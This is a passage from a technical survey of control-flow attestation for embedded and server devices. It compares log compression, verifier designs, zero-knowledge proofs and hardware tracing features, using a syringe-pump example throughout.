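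The grammar was smaller than a kilobyte for 11 of the 15 benchmarks, most of which had raw logs of more than 100 megabytes. Tarfind and primecount are the main exceptions, presumably because their paths repeat less regularly. However, the prover builds the grammar after the program finishes, so it sends less data but still has to store the full log until then. The Raspberry Pi has a gigabyte of memory, but a low-end microcontroller may have 64 kilobytes or less and would need to compress the log while writing it.

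### Short symbols for expected paths

*SpecCFA* (Caulfield, Tyler and De Oliveira Nunes, 2024) shortens these logs on microcontrollers. A healthy device mostly repeats a few sub-paths that the verifier has received before. The verifier therefore selects the most likely sub-paths in advance and sends them to the prover, each with a short symbol. Whenever the latest log entries match one of these sub-paths, the prover replaces them with its symbol. If a symbol repeats consecutively, the prover records it once with a count.

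In the version of the pump handler with a motor loop, each motor step adds the blocks E and B to the log. If the verifier has named "E, B" as sub-path 1, a dose of 100 steps shrinks from 200 entries to the symbol 1 and the count 100. The prover counts only consecutive repeats, so the verifier can still see when the pump waits between two groups of steps. Replacing the symbols with their sub-paths restores the log exactly. An attack normally takes a path that the verifier didn't name, so it appears in full. The prover must authenticate the list of sub-paths and store it out of the attacker's reach. Otherwise, an attacker could register a malicious path under a harmless symbol.

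Caulfield and colleagues tested six small programs whose logs ranged from 1,740 to 54,600 bytes. A single well-chosen sub-path shortened an ultrasonic sensor's log by about 98 per cent and a syringe pump's by about 93 per cent. A temperature sensor needed two sub-paths for a similar reduction. The logs of a GPS receiver, a Geiger counter and a computer mouse shrank more gradually because no sequence dominated them.

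Shorter logs also save time, because a device with little memory has to stop the program whenever the log fills up, then sign the log and send it. In this test, the device did so every 256 bytes. Sending the pump's full log over the test's serial link would alone take at least 11 seconds. With two sub-paths, the time the prover spent running the program and preparing the evidence fell by 81 to 95 per cent for the two sensors and the pump, and by 13 to 47 per cent for the other three programs.

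The researchers built SpecCFA both as extra circuitry and as software in the TEE. The hardware version adds no running time. Its first sub-path uses 190 lookup tables and 107 flip-flops, the basic elements of a programmable chip, and each additional sub-path uses about 85 lookup tables and 49 flip-flops. In the software version, logging an event takes an average of 4.4 microseconds without sub-paths, 7.6 with one and 20.8 with eight. Even the slowest of these times is far below the 190 microseconds that Yadav measured for a switch alone, because the microcontroller has a simpler form of TrustZone that programs can call directly. Switching is therefore a much smaller problem on this chip than on the Raspberry Pi, while storing and sending the log is a larger one.

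These reductions depend on predicting the sub-paths well. Caulfield and colleagues chose the sub-paths for the main tests by inspecting the programs and their earlier logs. Selecting them automatically from earlier logs worked about as well or better, but selecting them from the code alone worked worst, so the reductions would be smaller at first for a newly deployed program.

Tyler and colleagues' RESPEC-CFA extends SpecCFA to the entries that match no sub-path. It relies on two regularities in the log's addresses. Neighbouring addresses usually begin with the same digits, so the prover records the shared prefix once and then only the endings, until the prefix changes. Some endings are also far more common than others, so the verifier uses earlier logs to build a Huffman code, which gives the most common endings the shortest codes, and sends the table to the prover. In the paper's example,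 the prover drops the prefix 0824 from the four-byte address 08246188 and encodes the remaining 6188 in two bits.

| Method | Reduction in log size across six programs |
|---|---|
| Shared prefixes | 48.5–49.2% |
| Huffman code | 50.8–71.5% |
| Both | 68.7–90.1% |
| Both, with SpecCFA's sub-paths | 91.5–99.7% |

With two-byte prefixes on four-byte addresses, the first method can save at most half, and it came close to that limit on every program. Adding both methods to SpecCFA made its logs a further 64 to 86 per cent smaller. The extension takes up 1,140 bytes of program memory, plus 737 to 1,000 bytes for the Huffman table.

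Tyler and colleagues acknowledge that the table can be larger than the saving from one attestation, although the prover can reuse it. They also built the codes from earlier logs of the same programs they tested, which favours the method. Without an earlier log, the method saves little or nothing. Rare values get the longest codes, so unusual behaviour makes the log longer, and an attack may fill the device's memory faster than normal operation does.

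## How the verifier judges a trace

An authentic log shows which path a program took, but not whether the program should have taken it. If the syringe pump reports a jump from block D to block B, the verifier can call this an attack only if it already knows that the pump's program has no such edge.

A verifier can judge a trace in several ways. C-FLAT's verifier looks up each result in a table of approved runs. A verifier could instead run the program itself on the same input and compare the two paths. OAT's verifier replays the log against the control-flow graph and checks returns against a shadow stack, which is the verifier's own call stack. A verifier can also train a statistical model on healthy runs and reject any run that differs too much from them.

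| Method | What the verifier needs | What it can miss | What it can wrongly reject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table of approved runs | Digests or logs of all legitimate runs | Attacks that follow an approved path | Legitimate runs that nobody recorded |
| Re-execution | The binary and every input to the run | Attacks that happen again in the second run | Runs whose inputs or timing it can't reproduce exactly |
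| Replay with a shadow stack | A CFG, from the source code or the binary | Attacks along edges that the graph allows | Runs that use an edge missing from the graph |
| Learned model | Traces of healthy runs | Attacks that resemble healthy runs | Healthy but unusual runs |

Re-execution can be a stricter test because it checks the trace against a single path instead of a set of permitted ones, but only if that path is correct. If the verifier feeds the attacker's overlong message to an identical copy of the pump's program, the copy may overflow in the same way and take the same hijacked path. The verifier therefore needs a version that checks the bounds of every memory access. It also needs everything that influenced the original run, including key presses, sensor readings and interrupt timing, which usually only the prover can supply. Most published verifiers replay the log against a CFG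 instead.

### A call with too many destinations

Replay is only as reliable as the CFG, and indirect calls often make the CFG inaccurate. Suppose the pump has a settings menu that anyone can open. The menu calls a function through a pointer, `action`, which the program sets only to `show_status` or `set_volume`. A third function, `move_plunger`, also takes one number, but the program calls it through a different pointer after checking the login.

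An analysis that can follow every assignment to `action` gives the menu's call two edges. If the pointer passes through several data structures, the analysis may lose track of it. Analysis tools then usually add an edge to every function that might fit, because leaving out a real destination would make the verifier reject legitimate runs. The menu's call now has an edge to `move_plunger`. An attacker who overwrites `action` with that function's address can move the plunger without logging in, and the path is valid according to the graph.

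The number of extra edges depends on the tool. Ammar and colleagues describe binary-analysis tools that let an indirect call reach any function whose address the program uses as data. TypeArmor, which is more selective, compares the number of arguments a call supplies with the number each function expects. Neither rule would exclude `move_plunger`. The Control Jujutsu attack exploited such extra edges in the web servers Apache and nginx, whose coding practices defeat analyses that ignore a call's context.

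A verifier can avoid most of these extra edges by building its graph from recorded runs, but Pott and colleagues warn that it may then reject legitimate runs, as a verifier using C-FLAT's database could. *One for All and All for One* (Chilese, Mitev and colleagues, 2024) cites a study in which earlier methods of approximating a CFG missed an average of 34.9 per cent of a program's basic blocks.

Larger programs add further difficulties:

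- **Shared libraries.** The machine loads these when the program starts, so the verifier needs a graph for each library version and must join it to the program's own. Pointers that cross the boundary are especially hard to resolve. Ammar and colleagues note that work on control-flow attestation has largely avoided the problem by keeping to embedded programs.
- **Threads.** If two threads write to one log, a return in one can follow a call in the other. A verifier with a single shadow stack would reject this as an attack, so it needs to know which thread produced each event and keep a separate stack for each.
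- **Generated code.** A just-in-time compiler writes new machine code while the program runs, so nobody can extract that code's CFG in advance.

An interpreter has the same CFG whatever script it runs, so checking a trace against that CFG reveals little about the script. The interpreter's main loop jumps to the routine for whichever instruction comes next in the script, and almost any order is legitimate. *Extending Layered Attestation into ARM Application Run-Times* (2026) describes a scheme that logs control flow in CPython, the standard Python interpreter, for a remote verifier to inspect. A CFG check on such a log could show that nobody had hijacked the interpreter, but a malicious script would pass.

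### ScaRR: a table of short paths

*ScaRR* (Toffalini, Losiouk and colleagues, 2019) was designed to attest larger programs, such as those in cloud virtual machines. It keeps C-FLAT's table of approved paths but splits the paths into short pieces at checkpoints, which include the start and end of a thread, system calls, calls to library functions, and the blocks where loops and recursive calls repeat. Between two checkpoints, the prover records the calls, returns and branches it executes in a "list of actions". It then hashes the list and reports a measurement consisting of the starting checkpoint, the final checkpoint and the hash.

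In the pump's handler with a motor loop, A is a checkpoint because the run starts there, B because it is the head of the loop, and D because it sends the reply through a system call. Four entries cover every refusal and every dose:

| From | To | List of actions |
|---|---|---|
| A | B | A→B |
| A | D | A→C |
| B | B | B→E |
| B | D | B→D |

Because each motor step produces its own measurement, the verifier can also determine the order of the iterations, which C-FLAT's counters don't record. The number of entries needed still depends on where the checkpoints are. Forty two-way decisions in a row need only 80 entries with a checkpoint after each one, but 2^40 with none in between.

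The verifier checks that each measurement is in the table and that it starts at the checkpoint where the previous one ended. These two checks miss some attacks. In one of Toffalini and colleagues' examples, a program calls the same printing function twice, and an attacker makes the second call return to the instruction after the first call. The program then repeats part of its work, but every piece of the path is in the table and starts where the previous one ended. To catch this, the verifier maintains a shadow stack, using the calls and returns that the table lists for each piece.

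Toffalini and colleagues tested ScaRR on SPEC CPU 2017, a standard set of demanding programs, using a desktop-class Intel processor. The prover produced between 250,000 and just over 400,000 measurements per second, and the verifier checked an average of 2 million per second, so it could keep up with one prover. Earlier verifiers processed between 110 and 30,000 control-flow events per second. The slowest used symbolic execution, which treats unknown inputs as variables and works out which paths they allow.

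These speeds don't measure how much the programs slowed down, and Toffalini and colleagues did not report that. The prover enters the kernel at every recorded event, which they list as a limitation. They also had to turn off compiler optimisation to match the blocks they analysed with those in the final binary, and the matching still failed for two benchmarks, lbm and omnetpp. The analysis sometimes failed to find the right destinations for calls to virtual functions, a kind of indirect call common in C++. ScaRR also needs the program's source code, or source reconstructed from the binary, and it does not cover just-in-time compilation. Toffalini and colleagues argue from the design that ScaRR would detect return-oriented and similar attacks, but they did not test it against any.

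### ReCFA: folding repeated events

*ReCFA* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2021) uses neither the table nor the source code. Its prover records calls, returns and indirect jumps but not conditional branches. It also skips direct calls that the verifier can infer from the preceding event, which eliminated about 40 per cent of the call sites in the test programs.

The prover then folds loops, keeping only one copy of each distinct sequence of events within a loop. If the pump turns its motor by calling a function, a dose of 100 steps produces 100 calls and 100 returns, and folding leaves one of each. A hijacked call or return would remain in the trace because it differs from the normal sequence. But folding doesn't record how many times a sequence repeated, so the verifier could not detect C-FLAT's second test attack, which changed only the dose.

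The prover compresses the folded log with a general-purpose algorithm and sends it to the verifier. The verifier restores the skipped calls, compares each indirect call with the destinations that TypeArmor permits, and checks returns against a shadow stack. Some C programs legitimately use `longjmp` to jump out of several functions at once, so the verifier discards entries from the shadow stack until one matches the return. An attacker could therefore redirect a return to any return address further down the shadow stack without being detected.

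Zhang and colleagues used 12 programs from SPEC CPU 2006, an older version of the same suite. The results below are for five of them, compiled with GCC.

| Benchmark | Original running time | Prover's time with ReCFA | Events recorded | Events after folding and repeat removal | Verifier's time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| milc | 12.0 s | 13.7 s | 312 million | 15,400 | 0.02 s |
| h264ref | 27.9 s | 40.9 s | 2,060 million | 40 million | 41 s |
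| perlbench | 1.3 s | 4.5 s | 25 million | 15 million | 19 s |
| gobmk | 5.4 s | 9.1 s | 61 million | 51 million | 45 s |
| gcc | 1.5 s | 6.9 s | 188 million | 98 million | 60 s |

Folding works very well on milc, a repetitive physics simulation, and poorly on gobmk, which plays Go. The verifier processes about 1 million events per second on average, but for gcc it took nearly nine times as long as the prover, so a server monitoring many such machines would fall far behind.

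The prover's reported average overhead is 42.3 per cent. This average is based on total running times, so long benchmarks dominate it. The individual overheads of the GCC-compiled programs range from 0 to 360 per cent and average about 77 per cent. Instrumentation failed on a twelfth program, sjeng, and the prototype does not support threads.

Unlike Toffalini and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues tried real exploits, one each against Apache, nginx and the video software ffmpeg. The verifier detected all three and identified the illegal edge in each. In nginx, a function that sends output had called one that starts a new process. The Apache and nginx exploits came from Control Jujutsu, but TypeArmor's rule happened to forbid the edges they used. An attacker who chose a function with a suitable number of arguments would have passed the check. The ffmpeg binary was too large to instrument in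 full, so the researchers instrumented only the part relevant to the exploit.

### Learning from one healthy run

Chilese and colleagues avoid the CFG problem with RAGE, a verifier that needs neither a complete CFG nor the program's code. It uses a graph neural network, which computes a set of numbers for each node from its own features and those of its neighbours.

1. The prover sends the addresses of the basic blocks it executed, in order.
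2. The verifier builds a graph of that run. It records features of each block, such as how often the program visited it, when it first did so and how long it waited between visits.
3. The network condenses each block's features and surroundings into 24 numbers. Chilese and colleagues train it on a single healthy run by making it reconstruct the run's edges from these numbers.
4. To judge a new run, the verifier matches each block in one run with the most similar block in the other. The largest difference between matched blocks is the distance between the runs.
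5. The verifier rejects the run if this distance exceeds a threshold, set at two standard deviations above the average for ten other healthy runs.

The network has only 8,128 parameters, and the verifier needs just 11 healthy runs for each program. But the threshold will cause false alarms on some healthy runs, about 2.3 per cent of them if the distances follow a normal distribution.

| Program | Healthy runs rejected | Control-flow hijacks detected | Data-only attacks detected |
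|---|---|---|---|
| sglib-combined | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| AES encryption | 0.8% | 99.1% | 78.9% |
| DES encryption | 9.1% | 99.7% | 100% |
| primecount | 3.7% | 72.0% | 53.0% |
| Average of 18 Embench programs | 3.2% | 97.0% | 94.6% |

At the average false-alarm rate, a healthy device that attested once a minute would raise about 46 alarms a day. That is too many for a verifier that shuts a device down after each alarm, though it might be tolerable if an alarm only triggered a closer check.

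The attacks in the table are synthetic. Chilese and colleagues created the hijacks by inserting between 5 and 500 randomly chosen block addresses into a healthy trace, and the data-only attacks by inserting about 2,000 steps that used only edges already in the trace. Changing `auth` in the pump would alter far fewer steps, and changing `reply` would alter none. RAGE also detected all 40 real exploits in a separate test, but those were easier to detect because they opened a command shell or ended the program instead of returning to normal operation.

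### Proving that a path is valid without showing it

A program that branches on the bits of a secret key reveals the key through its path, so Chilese and colleagues go too far in arguing that block addresses reveal nothing about the content of a prover's computation. *ZEKRA* (2023) is designed for a verifier that may follow the protocol but misuse what it learns about the program or its data. It uses a zero-knowledge proof to show that the path follows the CFG without revealing anything else.

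Producing such a proof takes far more computing than a small device can manage, so the prover hands the job to a more powerful machine, the worker, as *Convincing Without Revealing* (Debes, 2022) describes. The prover signs a hash of its path, mixed with the verifier's nonce and a random value that prevents the verifier from guessing the path. The worker receives the path and the CFG and shows that they satisfy a fixed set of equations. The equations check that both match their published hashes, that every step leads to a permitted neighbour, that every return matches its call on a shadow stack, and that the path starts and ends at the expected blocks. The worker can't forge a valid proof, but it sees the path, so the prover must trust it to keep the path private.

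Debes tested ZEKRA on programs from Embench-IoT, the suite that Yadav used for BLAST. The verifier needed about 2 milliseconds to check a proof, whatever the size of the CFG or path.

The worker's job grows with both the length of the path and the size of the CFG. Each step of the path requires three lookups in tables about as long as the CFG's list of blocks. With the method Debes chose, a lookup in a table of *n* entries takes about 2√*n* + log₂*n* equations. For a CFG of 1,024 blocks, that is 74 equations per lookup and 222 per step. A path of a million steps would need more than 200 million equations for the lookups alone, and many of the whole-program runs in Yadav's tests had hundreds of millions of control-flow events. Each set of equations also handles paths only up to a fixed length, so shorter paths need padding and longer ones require a larger set.

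A correct proof can't compensate for a poor CFG. If the graph allows the pump's menu to call `move_plunger`, the worker can prove that the attacker's path is valid. Because the verifier never sees the path, it can't check for anything suspicious that the equations don't cover.

### Finding the cause of an attack

Ammar and colleagues argue that research has mostly overlooked the analysis of evidence. They found that many papers leave the verifier as future work, and that most others only check the log against a CFG or a shadow stack, which the device could do itself. They name ZEKRA and RAGE as the only exceptions, and conclude that nobody had yet shown that remote analysis can uncover complex attacks and their causes.

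The complaint is somewhat overstated, since ScaRR and ReCFA both include working verifiers with measured speeds, but it is fair about what those verifiers can detect. ReCFA caught three exploits by applying a rule that TypeArmor already enforces locally. ZEKRA changes who performs the check without making it stricter. RAGE goes beyond the CFG, but the evidence that it catches subtle attacks comes from synthetic traces.

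Finding the cause is harder than detecting the attack, because the first illegal edge usually comes after the mistake that made it possible. In the pump, the log shows a bad return from block D, but the bug is the unchecked copy in block A. *On the Verification of Control Flow Attestation Evidence* addresses this problem with SABRE, a tool that works back from the illegal jump to the corrupted address and the instruction that overwrote it, then generates a patch for the binary. SABRE handles buffer overflows and use-after-free bugs, in which a program keeps using memory it has released.

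This kind of analysis depends on details that some schemes discard. For example, a buffer overflow often comes from a copying loop that runs too many times, and ReCFA drops the extra iterations that a full log would show. The verifier also needs the log from the run in which the attack took place, but *Boosting Device Utilization in Control Flow Auditing* (2026) points out that an attacker who controls the prover's software may stop the prover from sending it.

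## Recording branches with tracing hardware

Most of the schemes described so far insert instructions that make the attested program report its branches. On C-FLAT's syringe pump, this extra work roughly doubled the running time. But the processor already computes the destination of every branch in order to fetch the next instruction. A circuit that copies these destinations can record the path while the program runs at full speed. It also works on unmodified programs, which removes the risk that a rewriting tool misses a branch.

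Some researchers have designed their own recording circuits, which a manufacturer would have to build into a new chip. Others have reused debugging features that Intel and Arm already include in their processors.

### LO-FAT: hashing beside the pipeline

Dessouky and colleagues attached LO-FAT to Pulpino, a small open-source microcontroller that uses the RISC-V instruction set. It produces the same kind of evidence as C-FLAT, a digest with separate records for loops, but in hardware:

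1. A branch filter reads the address and instruction that the processor executes in each clock cycle. It picks out the branches, jumps and returns, and stores the source and destination of each.
2. Outside loops, each pair of addresses goes straight to a hash engine.
3. Inside a loop, a loop monitor notes a 1 for each conditional branch the program takes and a 0 for each one it doesn't. By the end of an iteration, these bits form a number that identifies the route.
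4. The circuit uses this number to look up a counter. If the counter is at zero, the route is new and the engine hashes its branches. Otherwise, the circuit only adds one to the counter.
5. When the attested code ends, the hardware signs the digest, the loop records and the verifier's nonce.

LO-FAT has no instrumentation to mark loops, so it has to recognise them as the program runs. It treats a backward jump as a loop unless the instruction also saves a return address, which would make it a function call. Dessouky and colleagues based this rule on the code that the RISC-V compiler produces.

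The hash engine accepts one pair of addresses per cycle. After nine pairs it has a full block and can't take more for three cycles, so a small buffer holds any branches that arrive during that time. LO-FAT needs two cycles to process a branch and five to close a loop, but the processor doesn't wait for it. In a cycle-accurate simulation with code from the syringe pump and other embedded programs, attestation added nothing to the running time, though signing and sending the report still take time afterwards.

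LO-FAT adds about 20 per cent to Pulpino's logic and needs 1.5 megabits of dedicated on-chip memory, nearly all of it for loop counters. It records each route through a loop in up to 16 bits, so each loop needs 2^16 eight-bit counters, and the design supports three levels of nested loops. The counters therefore take up nearly 200 kilobytes, three times the memory of a 64-kilobyte microcontroller. Most of them stay at zero because a real loop uses few of its possible routes, but this layout lets the circuit find any counter in one cycle. On a programmable test chip, LO-FAT ran at up to 80 MHz, fast enough to keep pace with Pulpino.

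The fixed sizes also limit what LO-FAT can record. Each indirect branch uses four of a route's 16 bits, so a route with four of them has no room for conditional branches. An eight-bit counter can't count past 255, but Yadav's loop counts for the syringe pump imply more than 3,000 iterations for half a millilitre, so a real pump would probably need wider counters.

### ATRIUM: hashing the instructions that ran

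LO-FAT hashes the addresses of branches but not the instructions between them. It relies on static attestation at boot to identify those instructions, and assumes that they don't change afterwards. An attacker with physical access to the memory could mount a time-of-check-to-time-of-use attack, supplying the approved code while the prover hashes it and different code when the processor runs it. If the attacker replaces block B in the pump's handler with a block of the same length that ends in the same jump, every address in the path stays the same, and so does the digest.

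In *Atrium*, Zeitouni, Dessouky and colleagues (2017) demonstrated such attacks on earlier attestation schemes and designed a circuit to resist them. ATRIUM captures instructions as the processor executes them and includes them in its hashes, so the evidence covers the code that ran and not only the code in memory at boot. It stores the hashes in memory during the run and includes them in the report. Zeitouni and colleagues describe the added chip area and running time as minimal, and Sha and colleagues note that ATRIUM needs less on-chip memory than LO-FAT. The later LiteHAX design also records the addresses of data the program reads and writes.

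*RAP-Track* (Joia Neto, Caulfield and De Oliveira Nunes) points out that all such designs require newly fabricated chips, so existing devices can't use them.

### Intel Processor Trace

Intel has included a tracing feature called Processor Trace in its processors since the fifth Core generation. It is meant for debugging and performance analysis, and writes compressed packets to main memory. *DeepCheck* (2019) describes the three kinds of packet that record control flow:

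- Taken/not-taken packets contain one bit for each conditional branch.
- Target packets give the destination of an indirect jump, an indirect call or a return.
- Flow-update packets record interrupts and exceptions, which can occur at any point in a program.

Direct jumps and calls leave no entry, as in OAT's log. Suppose that in the pump's handler with a motor loop, block A takes its branch when the login is valid, and block B takes its branch when motor steps remain.

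| Execution | Packets | Path after decoding |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted request, two motor steps | Bits 1, 1, 1, 0; target: main loop | A, B, E, B, E, B, D, main loop |
| Refused request, then a hijacked return to B | Bit 0; target: B; bits 1, 0; target: main loop | A, C, D, B, E, B, D, main loop |

The decoder needs a copy of the program. In the first execution, it starts at A, and the first 1 sends it to B. The second 1 sends it to E, which always jumps back to B, so the decoder follows that jump without using a packet. It continues until the return in D, where it reads the target packet. In the second execution, the target packet shows the illegal return from D to B.

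Dessouky and colleagues rejected Processor Trace because it leaves out events that static analysis can infer. These omissions are an obstacle for LO-FAT's running hash, which takes every branch as input, but matter much less for a log that the verifier replays against the CFG.

The amount of trace data depends on the program. Conditional branches add little data, but each return can require an address. Yadav's crc32 benchmark made 174 million calls in 11.6 seconds. At eight bytes each, the return addresses alone would take up 1.4 gigabytes, or about 120 megabytes per second before compression. If packets arrive faster than the processor can write them out, it drops some and inserts an overflow marker.

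### Smaller buffers on Arm and Intel processors

CoreSight is Arm's family of debugging and tracing components. *Towards a hardware-assisted information flow tracking ecosystem for ARM processors* (2018) describes a typical arrangement on the Zedboard, a development board. Each processor core has a trace macrocell that records branches and other changes to the normal order of instructions. The resulting trace packets go either to a 4-kilobyte buffer on the chip or through a port to programmable logic, which can process them as they arrive.

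*Object-to-Source Mapping under Optimization* (2026) reports a test on a Cortex-M7 microcontroller with a 2-kilobyte trace buffer. Evaluating a two-part condition 12 times produced 128 bytes of trace, a rate that would fill the buffer in fewer than 200 evaluations. Sending the trace off the chip avoids this limit, but Dessouky and colleagues note that fast tracing on Arm typically requires proprietary hardware.

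Restricting the trace to the code of interest would help, but microcontrollers offer few ways to do this. According to *μAFL* (2022), their trace macrocells start the trace on one event and stop it on another, and can't simply include or exclude a region of code. The chips also have very few comparators for defining the start and stop events.

Some small Arm processors have a simpler feature, the Micro Trace Buffer, which records in memory the source and destination of every jump, call and return. On the Cortex-M33 system that Joia Neto and colleagues used, the buffer holds at most 4 kilobytes, or 512 entries of two four-byte addresses each.

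Intel's last-branch records hold only the most recent branches in a set of registers. An older Intel feature, Branch Trace Store, can record a longer history, but Dessouky and colleagues judged that both features slow the processor too much for attestation. Last-branch records are more useful for local enforcement, where a defence such as PathArmor inspects the recent path on the machine itself.

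| Feature | Buffer | When the buffer is full | Who controls it | Use with a TEE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel Processor Trace | Main memory, in a size the kernel chooses | Overwrites old packets, stops or alerts the kernel, depending on the settings | The kernel | Can't trace production SGX enclaves |
| CoreSight trace macrocell | 2 or 4 KB in the examples above, or an outside port | Overwrites the oldest packets in circular mode | Privileged software or a debugger | Can trace programs inside TrustZone |
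| Micro Trace Buffer | Up to 4 KB in the example above | Overwrites the oldest entries, but can raise an alarm first | The TEE, if it reserves the controls | TrustZone can use it to trace outside programs |
| Last-branch records | Typically 16 or 32 branches | Overwrites the oldest branch | The kernel | Can't trace production SGX enclaves |

These are all CPU features, and GPU makers offer no comparable public feature. Tracing inside a TEE is also risky because a program's path can reveal its secrets. On some Arm devices, an attacker who controls the operating system can use the tracing hardware to observe more privileged software.

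### Lost packets and slow decoding

A circular buffer suits debugging, where a programmer mainly needs to see what happened just before a crash, but in attestation it lets an attacker erase the evidence of an attack. After hijacking the pump, the attacker could let the program run normally until harmless branches had overwritten the malicious ones. With a Micro Trace Buffer of 512 entries, that could take a fraction of a second.

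A gap also makes the surviving packets harder to use. The decoder can't interpret a 1 or 0 without knowing which branch it belongs to, so it has to skip ahead to a synchronisation point that gives the program's location. Even then, the shadow stack lacks any calls made during the gap, so the verifier can't check the matching returns. An attestation scheme must therefore either empty the buffer before it fills or treat a gap as a failure.

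Tracing hardware does not speed up the verifier. A verifier as fast as ReCFA's would need nearly 15 minutes to check the 880 million events that OAT would report for Yadav's primecount benchmark, which runs for 15 seconds. Decoding the packets would take additional time, because the decoder has to follow the binary from branch to branch.

### Attestation with existing tracing features

Papamartzivanos and colleagues' scheme uses Intel Processor Trace sparingly. According to Sha and colleagues, it normally monitors a program with eBPF, a Linux facility for running small programs in the kernel, which collects details such as the program's configuration, commands and system calls. Processor Trace starts only when these details violate a requirement, and it records execution in detail to help explain the violation. This keeps the trace short, but the trace may start too late to include the jump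 that began the attack. A hijack that causes no visible violation would not be traced. Joia Neto and colleagues add that the scheme considers only one target function, since tracing a whole region of code can produce very large logs.

In *LAHEL*, Arias, Sullivan and colleagues (2020) connect a separate circuit to CoreSight instead of modifying the processor core. They tested it on a Zynq-7000, which combines Arm cores with programmable logic, and report better performance than earlier attestation schemes. LAHEL logs every branch the program takes and counts the ones it doesn't, so a loop fills the log with repeated addresses. Arias and colleagues' claim that the design needs no hardware changes is true only of the processor core. A manufacturer would still have to build the extra circuit into a new chip, as Burmester (2022) notes in *Retrofitting Remote Control-Flow Attestation for ARM TrustZone*.

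Burmester avoids this by capturing the CoreSight trace on the device itself. The prototype extends OP-TEE, an open-source operating system for TrustZone, to attest programs that run inside TrustZone. A verifier compares the traces with a CFG. Burmester found the overhead reasonable for typical programs on a low-end Arm board, but concluded that different debugging hardware would improve it.

On microcontrollers, the Micro Trace Buffer records branches without slowing the program, but it wastes space on direct jumps. In Joia Neto and colleagues' tests, its logs were between 1.9 and 217 times as large as those of TRACES, a scheme that uses instrumentation. Their own scheme, RAP-Track, rearranges the program so that the buffer records only what the verifier needs:

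1. Before deployment, a tool divides the program's code into two regions. Ordinary instructions and direct jumps stay in the first. Indirect calls, most returns and other branches with uncertain outcomes move to the second, and a direct jump takes each one's original place.
2. The TEE hashes the code, locks it against changes and sets four comparators that mark the boundaries of the regions. Recording starts when the processor enters the second region and stops when it goes back to the first.
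3. For an ordinary if-else, the buffer records an entry only if the program takes the branch. The verifier interprets a missing entry as the other outcome.
4. For a simple loop with a predictable number of iterations, the program calls the TEE once to log the loop's condition. Other loops produce an entry for each iteration.
5. When the log reaches a set size, the hardware interrupts the program. The TEE then signs and sends a partial report before the program continues, so no entries are lost.

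Most of the test programs' logs fitted into 4 kilobytes, so the prover needed to send only one report. RAP-Track increased the number of processor cycles by 2 to 62 per cent, compared with 7 to 1,309 per cent for TRACES. Most of RAP-Track's remaining overhead comes from the extra jumps between the two regions. The prototype assumes a single core with no operating system, and it disables interrupts outside the TEE while the attested program runs, which could be a problem for a pump that must react to an alarm button.

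LO-FAT's zero overhead and the lower end of RAP-Track's range are below 5 per cent, but some programs slow down by much more, so these results don't support a general claim that hardware recording adds less than 5 per cent overhead. The figures cover only the prover and exclude the time that the verifier spends decoding and checking the trace.

### HPCCFA: inferring the path from event counts

Processors also have performance counters, which count events such as executed instructions and memory reads. *LightFAt* (2024) uses them for attestation. After the program reaches a point the verifier has chosen, a trusted service on the prover records instructions per cycle and cache accesses for a set period, then signs the results. A machine learning model at the verifier classifies the run as healthy or malicious. LightFAt needs a statistical model because the counts can vary even when a program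 takes the same path twice. Sha and colleagues give its accuracy as 95 per cent on an AMD desktop processor.

Pott and colleagues use only counters that always give the same result for the same instructions. Their scheme, HPCCFA, runs on Keystone, an open-source TEE for RISC-V processors, and places the traced program and its checker in separate enclaves. A trusted security monitor switches the processor between the enclaves and the operating system.

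1. The security monitor starts the counters when the traced enclave begins to run and stops them when it exits, for example to send a message.
2. At each exit, the monitor blocks the operating system's access to the memory it shares with the traced enclave. It passes the counts and the exit's location to the checker.
3. The checker searches the CFG for a path from the previous exit to this one that would produce exactly these counts.
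4. If such a path exists, the monitor unblocks the shared memory. Otherwise, it stops the traced enclave and keeps the memory blocked.

A hijacked enclave can therefore run for a while but can't send stolen data through the shared memory. It also can't alter the counts, which only the monitor controls. The traced enclave's attestation includes the expected hash of its checker, and the enclave can't run until that checker is attached.

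To decide whether a path fits, the checker treats the counts as a vector *m* and looks for whole numbers *x*, none of them negative, such that

`m = p + x_1·v_1 + … + x_n·v_n`

*p* contains the counts for a path without loops, each *v* contains the counts for one iteration of a loop, and each *x* is a number of iterations. Suppose the pump's handler executes 20 instructions, 3 branches and 6 memory reads without any motor steps, and each step adds 5, 2 and 1 to these counts. Three steps give (35, 9, 9). If an attack adds a block with counts (4, 1, 2), the total becomes (39, 10, 11). The checker rejects this total because no number of motor steps can produce it.

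If the handler also has a waiting loop that adds (4, 1, 2) per iteration, the same attack produces the same totals as three motor steps and one wait, so the checker accepts it. The more loops a program has, the more totals are possible. HPCCFA also accepts any number of iterations, so, like ReCFA, it would miss a changed dose.

Pott and colleagues tested HPCCFA on an enclave that creates a key pair, signs a message and verifies the signature. They simulated attacks by removing, replacing or inserting a single basic block in the recorded path. A segment is the stretch of execution between two exits. The first detection rate below weights all segments equally, and the second weights them by instruction count.

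| Setup | Altered segments detected | Detected, weighted by instructions | Running time (0.81 s without HPCCFA) | Checking time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 counters, 30 segments | 74–75% | 0% | 1.88 s | 1 min 29 s |
| 17 simulated counters, 30 segments | 89–91% | 0–13% | Not measured | 1 min 40 s |
| 17 simulated counters, 102,619 segments | 100% | 100% | 11.7 s | 23 min 13 s |

The weighted rate is more informative because a few long segments contain almost all of the computation, and HPCCFA misses nearly every attack in them. HPCCFA did better on a simple program that prints a greeting, detecting 92 to 93 per cent of the same kinds of alteration with three counters and more than 99 per cent with 17.

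The perfect result came from adding 49 exits to the program by hand, some of them inside loops. These exits slowed the program by a factor of 14. The result also depended on 17 counters, but the test board can use only three at a time. Only 788 of the 102,619 segments were distinct, so a checker that reused earlier results could finish in 69 seconds. Pott and colleagues expect that a better implementation could halve the measurement overhead.

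HPCCFA should never reject a legitimate run if its control-flow graph is complete. To make the graph complete for function pointers, Pott and colleagues had to add the possible destinations with a compiler plug-in. HPCCFA doesn't support recursion, so they skipped the recursive functions in the enclave's supporting software.

The prototype also leaves out part of the design. The checker's enclave only saves the measurements to a file, and a Python program on a separate Intel server analyses them later. Pott and colleagues believe the approach could work with confidential virtual machines on Intel's TDX, where some counters also give repeatable results. However, TDX's trusted module would have to read those counters, and only Intel can modify it.

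## Protecting the recorder from the operating system

A signed path is only as trustworthy as the component that recorded it. If an attacker can edit the log before the prover signs it, or stop an event from reaching the log, the prover will put a valid signature on a false path.

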